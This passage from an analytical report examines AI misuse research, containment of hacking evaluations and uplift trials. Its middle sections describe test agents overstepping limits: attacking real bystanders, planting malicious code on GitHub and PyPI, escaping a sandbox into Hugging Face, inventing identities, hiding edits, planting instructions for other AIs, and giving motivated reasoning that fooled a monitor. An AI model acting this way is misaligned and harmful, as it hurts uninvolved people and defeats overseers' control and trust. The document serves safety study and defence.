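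| Step | Searching software for security holes | Faking sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and who would carry it out | Hackers, from individuals to governments | Individuals and online groups, targeting people they know or public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open-weight models | Attackers already have automated search tools | People used Photoshop and face-swapping programs, and one older bot made over 100,000 images |
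| 3. Describe the defenses that already exist | Layers of protection, rewards for reporting bugs, and defenders' own searches | Platforms can remove images, but little stops people from getting the software |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of criminals succeeding this way with open-weight models | Non-experts can now make images of a chosen person, and there are real victims |
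| 5. Ask how easily defenses could adapt | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | The models run on a phone or laptop, so containing them is not feasible, though platforms can act against the images |
| 6. State the assumptions and uncertainties | Defenders will keep up with the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released, even if later ones are safer |
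| Marginal risk, as judged in February 2024 | Low | Considerable |

The second and third steps establish how much harm people would suffer without the model. The fourth step is to determine how much harm the model adds, and the fifth is to determine how much of that added harm society could offset by improving its defenses. Researchers who skip the second and third steps can report only the total harm, and may attribute to the model harm that existed before it.

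Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to seven published studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. A study of personalized phishing emails, for instance, identified the threat clearly but did not examine whether the messages would get past the protections in email services and operating systems. A study of disinformation showed that a model makes propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the probably much larger cost of spreading it through accounts that platforms don't shut down. A study of whether open-weight models would help people obtain dangerous pathogens did not compare the models with what is already on the internet.

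As Kapoor and colleagues stress, this means only that none of the six studies shows an increase in risk on its own. It does not make the studies wrong, and some were never designed to make the comparison. The seven studies were also chosen to cover different subjects, so they cannot show what share of all misuse research has the same gap.

People who run misuse studies can accept most of this criticism and improve their work. OpenAI compared its models with the internet in a study of biological threats. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this much better than earlier work, but objected that finding information is only a small part of what a biological attack requires.

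They can also object that insisting on marginal risk may hide a growing danger. If ten successive models each let a scammer do 10% more than the one before, every release looks minor compared with its predecessor, but by the tenth the scammer can do 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as much as at the start. Kapoor and colleagues allow for more than one baseline, so a careful study could compare each new model with the tools of a fixed year as well as with the latest rival.

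A harder problem is that the best evidence for the fourth step, a record of people misusing the model, does not exist before release. The framework's designers also acknowledge that it leaves out risks nobody has thought of and offers no way to weigh the risks of a release against the benefits. Its conclusions also go out of date. The low rating for finding security holes described the models of early 2024, and the abilities that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos are a reason to redo that analysis.

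### Harmful models that escape

Limiting access to approved researchers may not keep a model from leaking. In early 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who accepted a license for noncommercial use. Someone soon leaked it, and two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the danger of misuse. Meta had not built LLaMA to do harm, but a model that a laboratory trains to run scams, in order to study it, could leak in the same way.

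The data from a test can be dangerous too. A developer can use a collection of successful attacks to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but someone else could use it to train a model to comply. One of the teams in the 2024 survey published all 38,961 of its attacks to help others test their models. Whether that was the right decision depends on whether defenders or attackers gain more from the data. Sometimes a test also affects systems outside it, as in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

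Critics compare this work with gain-of-function research on viruses, as Shevlane and colleagues did for new ways of making a model dangerous. The comparison holds in one important respect, since researchers in both fields create the thing they fear so that others can prepare for it. If it escapes, it can't be recalled, and people who never agreed to the experiment bear the risk. In both fields, a published method can also spread even if the virus or model itself stays contained.

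The comparison with virus research is weaker when it comes to how an escape happens. A virus can infect a careless worker and spread from person to person, whereas a model is a file that ordinarily does nothing until someone copies it and runs it. Defenders add that researchers can delete a harmful model when they have finished. They can, and deletion is worth requiring, but a laboratory can destroy its virus samples too. Deletion also doesn't remove copies that thieves have already taken, or undo the release of a method that researchers have already described in a paper.

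The other difference is that a harmful model may be easy to make without the laboratory's help. After Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, was released, users easily got around the filters meant to block pornography. Kilcher made GPT-4chan from a public model and public data, so if a closed laboratory had made it instead, stealing it would have done little more than save the thief some work.

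How much a leak matters therefore depends largely on the model the researchers started with. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at the computing prices of early 2024. Anyone can download those models, so stealing a harmful version saves the thief only the cost of the further training. But if a company removes the safeguards from a powerful model it has not released, a thief who steals it gets an expensive model that he could not have made himself. Kapoor and colleagues judge releases by how much risk they add, and the same test works for laboratory projects. Training a public model by ordinary methods adds little risk even if the result leaks, but applying a new method to an unreleased model could add a lot.

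Experience in computer security gives some support to researchers who study misuse. Programs such as Metasploit make attack tools available to anyone, but Sinha and colleagues argue that defenders have gained more from them than attackers have, because defenders can find and fix holes before an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the field has generally concluded it is better for everyone to have such tools than for only attackers to have them.

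But publishing flaws in ordinary software helps defenders because they can usually fix a flaw once they know about it, often with a small change to the code. Many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, as Sinha and colleagues explain. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to stop altered images from fooling image-recognition systems, with little progress. When there is no fix, publishing an attack helps attackers at once, while defenders can only add other layers of protection. That is a reason to keep harmful models and the methods for making them inside the laboratory for longer than security researchers usually keep a software flaw secret. There is still reason to build them, since developers need to know which weaknesses they cannot fix before they rely on a model.

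### Whether companies profit from alarm

A company that warns that its new model is dangerously good at something also advertises the model's abilities. Critics therefore suspect AI companies of welcoming frightening results, which can impress investors and make the company look responsible. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) makes the related charge that companies acknowledge the public's fears, point to their red-teaming as proof that they are dealing with those fears, and so build an image of safe and socially responsible innovation.

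Narayanan and Kapoor describe an opposite incentive, for developers not to find out about some kinds of misuse. If testers find that a model gives out dangerous information, the developer can train it to stop and so avoid bad press. But if they find that the model is useful for hacking in ways that no training can prevent, the developer has to admit that it is knowingly releasing a tool for attackers.

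Both incentives may affect the same company. It could publicize dangers that make its product look impressive or that it has already fixed, and look less closely for others. Neither incentive shows that a particular finding is false, but both give outsiders a reason to ask for a careful comparison before they believe a warning.

Narayanan and Kapoor want third parties to lead the testing but don't assume that outsiders are neutral. They noted in 2024 that much of the evidence on biological risks from language models had until recently come from groups funded by a few effective altruism organizations. Effective altruism is a movement to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members consider advanced AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. Members of the House science committee had also complained that the government was not open enough about how it planned to pay for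 outside evaluations.

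## Whether realistic tests can be kept away from outsiders

Real hackers can use the internet, so a model tested without it may look less capable than it is. But an agent with internet access can affect people who know nothing about the test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each found that agents in their hacking tests had attacked outsiders. AISI had deliberately opened the connection, Anthropic's had been left open by mistake, and OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

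### The malicious code on GitHub

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks built to resemble real ones. In each run, an AI agent had to break into the network and retrieve a protected piece of data, called the flag. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs on seven models. AISI had the developers' filters against hacking switched off, and it allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools and work in the conditions a capable human attacker would have.

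In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the exercise. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Ten runs are too few to show how often agents behave like this elsewhere, and the 19 actions were not independent, since most belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

That agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project on GitHub. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files to real people, and planted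 hidden instructions where it expected other AI systems to read them. One agent left public notes offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

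Nobody at AISI was watching the runs closely enough to stop the agent. The activity began on July 25. On July 28 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff traced it to the malicious code. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

### Why the agents did it

According to AISI, the agents were trying to finish the task. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward more transgressive solutions. This explains only part of what happened, because some agents attacked outsiders even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

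AISI also blamed its own choices. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved.

It was harder to establish whether Mythos 5 knew its targets were real. The agent had called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this at AISI by replaying the incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

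The researchers edited the summary of its work that the agent relied on just before it submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that described real people as simulated and added up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test and that the internet was real. The model resumed its task from the edited summary, but a simulator with no internet access made up the results of its actions. Separately, the researchers asked the model whether the attack would harm anyone.

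With about four of the statements added, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in all 25 trials with all 16 statements added. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 trials. Of the six other models compared, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm.

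Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was simulated, but its arguments were poor. The most common was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be a machine. Another was that the system clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such invalid arguments, all supporting the conclusion that let the agent continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards models for reaching conclusions that help them finish tasks, though they had only indirect evidence for this cause.

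The replay has its own weaknesses. The maintainer was simulated by then, so a model that said so during the replay was right. The gap between words and actions also depended on the question, and was clear in three models rather than six when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that Mythos 5 simply lacked information.

### Anthropic's open connection and OpenAI's escape

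Anthropic started looking for similar cases after OpenAI disclosed its own on July 21. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organizations. These counts don't give a reliable rate, because the review covered every run that might have had a connection, some of which may not have had one.

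An outside partner, Irregular, built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It recognized each time that the company was real, but this never made it stop. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials taken from that system to get further in. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target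 was real.

At first Anthropic considered all this closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't reliably act as its developer intends, because the models had been given false information. In September Anthropic withdrew that judgment. It had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the run, and they were much more likely to recognize that it came from real systems. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode from the same transcript. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from what Claude said about them.

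While assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in August, Anthropic also found a case it had missed because its first search left out a set of transcripts. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outsiders' systems after it failed to abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious.

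OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes this as the most severe activity of its kind that the company has found from its models. OpenAI first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem, but later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". METR's August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers. Neither account suggests that the agents were hostile to Hugging Face. An agent can apparently target an organization just because it expects to find something there that will help with a test.

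### Simulating the internet

A tester can avoid involving real bystanders by simulating them. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which one AI model simulates the outside world for another. Whenever the tested agent issues a command or writes to someone, the simulating model generates a plausible response, so the agent cannot reach any real system or person.

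The researchers had a model write 100 scenarios based on the recent incidents. In each one, the agent faces a difficult hacking challenge with a stated target. Earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to be on by accident. Most scenarios begin with a summary of that earlier work, so the researchers didn't have to simulate the many hours before the agent gets stuck. They ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. If the tested agent noticed a mistake in the simulation, the simulating model could go back and correct it.

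With its filters off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and the older GPT-5.5, which the researchers tested on fewer scenarios, never did. Some runs ended while the agent was still working toward an attack, so the rates might have been higher with longer runs. OpenAI's filters would probably have blocked much of this behavior.

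A simulation also allows experiments that would be indefensible on the open internet, such as changing the instructions to see when an agent attacks outsiders. In the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to take unsanctioned actions against outsiders, the researchers added one line: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The number of runs with such actions fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. At the lower rate, 122 such runs would still include about ten with attacks.

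They also found a fault in ordinary testing software. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked its operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. No operator was present, and the software always replied with a stock message telling the agent to proceed using its best judgment. In 44% of runs, the agent treated this reply as permission, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. AISI's tests use the same message.

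Järviniemi and colleagues later gave the 100 scenarios to eight models and checked the models' reasoning for statements that the results of their actions were fabricated.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Runs in which it stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
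| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 89% is a serious problem for the method. A model that treats the setting as empty of real people may attack more freely than it would on the real internet, and Souly and colleagues accept that this may have contributed to their results. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, so the result has some value, but it cannot predict how often GPT-6 Astra would attack a real project.

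Ignoring bad behavior whenever a model mentions a simulation would also be a mistake. Mythos 5 mentioned one while attacking real people, and OpenAI found that models suspected a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work is real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count such behavior as important evidence of misalignment.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also look safer than it is. Anthropic's newer models rarely attacked, but they were much more likely to reason that the exercise might be a test of their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models have better values or are just better at recognizing a test.

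The rates also depend heavily on the scenarios. Anthropic built its own simulation of a faulty hacking exercise that an agent could solve only by going outside the exercise's scope. Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs in that simulation, compared with 1% or less in AISI's test. A developer could therefore get a reassuring number by choosing easier scenarios.

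A simulated internet cannot measure hacking skill well, because if another model invents the response to an attack, testers don't learn whether the attack would have worked on real software. They still need a cyber range for that, but they can usually install the agent's tools beforehand and keep the range closed. The range shows what an agent can break into, and the simulation shows whether it is inclined to attack outsiders. Together they can answer most of the questions for which AISI opened the connection.

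Simulations cannot show how real strangers would respond to an agent's lies. Studying that is an experiment on people and needs their consent. Simulations may also miss behavior that nobody has thought to include. AISI modeled its scenarios on the July attack, and before July it had not expected agents to turn on members of the public.

### Rules for containing a test

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. On October 1, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests, and could now resume most of the paused tests. Anthropic had meanwhile paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and it set out conditions for restarting them in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The two sets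 of rules overlap a good deal.

AISI and Anthropic both make a closed environment the default. AISI staff must now justify any internet access they want for a hacking test, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that such access is no longer standard there. Anthropic requires its partners to check that the environment is closed before every evaluation. This check would have prevented the incidents at Irregular, which happened because each company misunderstood what the other had done.

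OpenAI's case shows that closing the environment may not be enough, because capable agents can escape. Anthropic therefore asks partners to have the model look for weaknesses in its own enclosure before the real test. People should supervise this closely, with the internet off and preferably with a second enclosure around the first. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, adds that testers should give agents as few permissions as possible, use passwords and keys that soon expire, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. AISI's four failures in 49 runs with a clear instruction support that warning. After the replay, AISI (2026) likewise concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

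Tests also need to be monitored while they run, by people or software. Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. Both organizations now want monitors that can intervene when an agent leaves the permitted area. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads an agent's reasoning after a run, and found that it would have missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Its new live monitors did catch the attack. AISI's alert in July likewise came from network traffic, which the agent could not explain away. A monitor should therefore compare an agent's actions with a written list of what it may do, whatever the agent says it believes.

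The easiest precautions concern the task. Testers should confirm that an agent can solve it by the intended route, and that no fictional target shares its name with a real company. Anthropic also wants prompts to give instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than claims such as "You do not have internet access". Such a claim does not prohibit internet access, and if it turns out to be false, it is evidence that the rest of the prompt may be false too.

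When containment fails, the people affected need to know. Anthropic identified its first three incidents by July 24 and wrote to the organizations on July 27. It reached two of them before it published. Neither had noticed the intrusion, so without the message they would have had no reason to change stolen credentials. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users the agent had interacted with.

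Testers also need to search their old logs, since nobody noticed the January break-in for seven months. In August AISI announced that it was auditing its own past tests for similar behavior. Anthropic's experience suggests starting with a complete list of the tests that could have had a connection, because even a careful search will miss problems in files that were left out of it.

Most of these rules are voluntary. Anthropic can refuse outside testers access to its unreleased models if they don't follow its conditions. AISI has less leverage over developers, and its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements" but to contribute to an industry-wide effort.

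### Whether the discovery justified the attack

AISI defended its work by calling the July attack "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". This defense has some merit. Anthropic's own tests before release had not shown that Mythos 5 would go so far, and the company admitted that it had never tried a hacking exercise that both showed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. The incident at AISI exposed the problem while the model was still restricted. Within two months, the institute had a simulation it could use to test other models for the same behavior, which benefits everyone who might later encounter such an agent.

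But AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, not looking for this behavior, and learned of it from a security alert. It called this a "controlled evaluation", but the exercise was hardly controlled for the maintainer, who had to deal with several invented people pressing for approval of malicious code. The test had no safeguard of its own at that point, so the maintainer, who knew nothing about the test, had to act as one.

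The institute could have learned nearly as much without reaching anyone outside the test. If a monitor had blocked the first malicious submission, the log would still have recorded an agent writing the code and trying to send it. AISI would have missed some of the most disturbing conduct, when the agent later created pressure through fake accounts and hid what it had done. But the September simulation produced similar conduct without real people as targets. In it, GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

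Unlike the Zurich team, whose plan required deceiving members of r/changemyview, AISI did not intend to deceive anyone, so the fair charge against it is carelessness. It also responded better than the Zurich researchers did, by stopping within an hour, publishing its mistakes and changing its practice. Even so, the people targeted have no duty to accept another such test. They bore a risk so that others could learn something, and the argument that somebody has to bear that risk is much weaker once testers know how to get most of the same knowledge from a simulation.

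### Who is liable

The Record reported in August that the incidents had raised questions about liability among policymakers. California took one of those questions to court on November 16, suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

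The suit could help settle who is legally responsible for an attack that no person ordered. The federal anti-hacking law that worries outside testers fits such a case poorly because it is aimed at deliberate intrusions, and nobody at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. Ordinary negligence law fits better, since liability depends on whether a reasonably careful company would have foreseen the danger and done more to prevent it. OpenAI can point out that it tried to seal the environment and that its agents got out through a flaw nobody knew about. California can answer that the company was testing how well these agents could hack, so it should have planned for the possibility that they would succeed.

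A state's lawsuit may matter more to bystanders than their own right to sue. The security company that ran the PyPI package could total its costs for investigating and repairing the damage, but a maintainer who lost a few hours to fake accounts would probably spend far more on a lawyer than a court would award. A ruling against OpenAI would not bind AISI, which is part of the British government.

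Whatever the court decides about July, later defendants who gave a capable agent an open connection, no clear limits and no live monitor will find it harder to claim they didn't know what might happen. Two testing organizations reported new cases on August 4 alone, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), and Järviniemi and colleagues cite others involving models from Meta and Google.

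## How much harmful models add to what people can already do

A test on a simulated network can show that an agent is able to break in, but not how much a criminal gains from having it. To measure that gain, researchers have to compare how well people do with and without the model. Several teams have done this in biology, but the main tests of hacking ability still lack this comparison.

### How an uplift trial works

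The design comes from medicine. Researchers recruit people who resemble the abuser they are worried about, often complete beginners, and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use the model and the internet, and the other only the internet. If people chose their own group, the more motivated ones might all pick the model, and their effort would look like an effect of the model. Random assignment tends to spread such people across both groups. Everyone then attempts the same task, and graders should not know which group each result came from.

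Researchers cannot ask volunteers to commit a crime, so they use a harmless task that needs similar skills. In a trial about fraud, for example, volunteers might try to win over an actor playing a bank clerk. Researchers learn less about the crime when the task is less like it.

Researchers can report uplift as the difference between the two groups' success rates or as their ratio. The ratio is easier to remember but can mislead. Suppose a model doubles the success rate at two tasks, one very hard and one fairly easy, and 1,000 people attempt each.

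| Task | Successes without the model | Successes with the model | Ratio | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Fairly easy | 400 | 800 | 2 | 400 |

The model doubles the success rate at each task, but this adds two successful people in one case and 400 in the other. The two may still matter more if each could kill thousands of people and each of the 400 could only cheat a shop out of $50. A reader therefore needs to know the success rates with and without the model, and roughly how much harm one success would cause.

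Uplift at a task also does not translate directly into more disasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, forecasters associated a fivefold increase in novices' success with a model's help, in a future laboratory trial, with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Nobody can check this judgment yet, but it makes sense that the two numbers differ, because a person who wants to cause an outbreak faces obstacles besides a lack of laboratory skill, and very few people want to cause one.

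### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The research group Active Site recruited 153 adults, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless research virus.

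One group of 77 could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 had search engines, videos and textbooks. Everyone took a four-hour class on using chatbots before the random assignment, and the only laboratory teaching they received was in safety. Participants gave informed consent and were paid by the hour, and a review board approved the plan, so people who object to experiments on strangers would have little reason to object to this one.

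Before the work began, the researchers had chosen their main measure, the share of people who completed three core tasks.

| Measure | With AI models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

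A P value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large in the models' favor if the models made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and the trial's was higher, so it found no significant effect on its main measure. Other results suggested a smaller benefit. The group with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more of its members reached that stage. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

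This does not show that the models were useless to novices. Only nine people in the trial finished the core tasks, so a few more or fewer in either group would have changed the result. On the main measure, the data are compatible with the models having cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The planners had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, respectively. Both sets of predictions were far too high, but in each the rate for the other group was a little over twice the rate for the internet group, and the trial's results do not rule out a difference that large. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. That is more than four times as many as took part,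 and each person would need two months of laboratory space.

The trial does set an upper limit on how much the models helped. If mid-2025 models had made novices five or ten times as successful at ordinary laboratory tasks, the researchers would very probably have noticed.

### Better at questions than at experiments

Trials of tasks done on a computer have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four collections that allowed the comparison, novices with AI also did better than experts who worked without it and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

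This study also has weaknesses, since only ten people answered the written questions, alternating between having the models and not having them, and the other 47 mostly did one programming task each. But even the low end of the interval is about equal to the largest effect that Hong and colleagues thought plausible in the laboratory. Based on this contrast, the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

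Models working alone had already done well on written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. o3 was one of the models available in the laboratory trial, but the novices who could use it still rarely finished its tasks.

An expert who writes a question has already decided what the problem is, described it in the right terms and left out what doesn't matter. A novice looking at a cloudy dish may not know what to ask, or may not recognize a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices using them, so the novices were failing to ask for good answers or failing to use them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture for analysis. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

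OpenAI also notes in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, that existing tests rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday lab results. To address this, it built a test of 100 routine tasks with raw data. That should make the test more realistic, although reading a photograph correctly is different from carrying out the physical lab work.

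People most often attribute the gap to a lack of manual skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because it is easier to copy a movement than to follow a description of one. But a lack of manual skill may be a weak safeguard. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue from long laboratory experience that misuse could require only basic skills. Some of the trial's results support them. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which the researchers had expected to be much harder.

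A reanalysis of the trial's chat records, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), gives a simpler reason for some of the failures. The models of mid-2025 often gave participants incorrect advice, including about which materials to use, whereas a 2026 model recommended the right ones. If bad advice stopped some of the novices, better models could remove that obstacle even if the novices' manual skills stayed the same. The reanalysis did not repeat the laboratory work, so it shows that the advice has improved but not how many more people would now succeed. It comes from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization whose staff also wrote the article on tacit knowledge and took part in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so the three sources are not independent.

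### Trials by developers

AI companies have run their own trials, generally with far fewer people. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic tested how much Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 would help novices acquire a biological weapon, and found notable uplift. The result was one reason Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules in 2025. Earlier trials like this had as few as eight to ten people.

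In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published a small trial that used a different baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing whether a pre-launch version of Reflection's model Beam would help a novice plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model, would. For a company deciding about a release, this comparison is in one way better than a comparison with the internet, because it measures what the new model adds to the AI that people can already get. But if Kimi K3 is dangerous, an equally dangerous new model will pass the test.

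Reflection found no statistically significant result and acknowledged that the study covered only one pathogen. It treated the trial as one piece of evidence among several. That is sensible, because a small trial can miss a large effect. Suppose ten people use each model, and three succeed with the old one and seven with the new one. The new model may well have more than doubled the success rate, but the difference would not be statistically significant. A company that concluded the new model added no risk would be mistaking a lack of data for evidence of safety.

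Small trials are more useful as grounds for caution than as evidence that a model is safe. If Anthropic was wrong to take precautions with Claude Opus 4, it spent some money unnecessarily and inconvenienced some customers. A company that wrongly declared its model safe could not undo the help the model had already given.

There is also no agreed point at which uplift becomes large enough to matter. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) proposes criteria for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One criterion counts only scenarios with at least 100 casualties. Under a rule like this, developers can no longer present help with a harmless classroom exercise as evidence about weapons, or dismiss real help because it would not cause a pandemic.

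### Training an open-weight model to do harm

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained it further, as a hostile user might (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They made private versions as capable as they could at threat-related biology tasks and hacking exercises.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI examined whether such training could raise the larger model to the level it classes as "High" capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It answered no to both questions. The altered versions did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below the High level in both fields. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI released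 the original model but not the altered versions.

This is about as close as a developer can come to testing a misuse before making it possible. OpenAI used some of the best training tools in the industry, so few abusers could have done better at the time. The laboratory trial is also slightly reassuring, because its novices had access to o3 itself and showed no significant gain on the main measure.

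These results are only partly reassuring. Wallace and colleagues ran automated tests on the altered models but did not test them with people, so they estimated what the models can do rather than how much they add to what people can already do. OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, also decided what counted as High. And the study describes what OpenAI could get gpt-oss to do with the methods of August 2025, while anyone with a copy of the model can combine it with later methods and tools.

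Wallace and colleagues hoped that their method would guide other developers. Reflection's trial is the nearest counterpart for a 2026 model, but it measured how well people planned with Beam, while OpenAI measured how harmful hostile training could make gpt-oss. A developer could combine the two methods by training a model toward harm, as OpenAI did, and then giving it to volunteers in a trial like Reflection's, with a harmless task in place of the dangerous one. No published study of a major release appears to have done both.

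### What models can hack in tests

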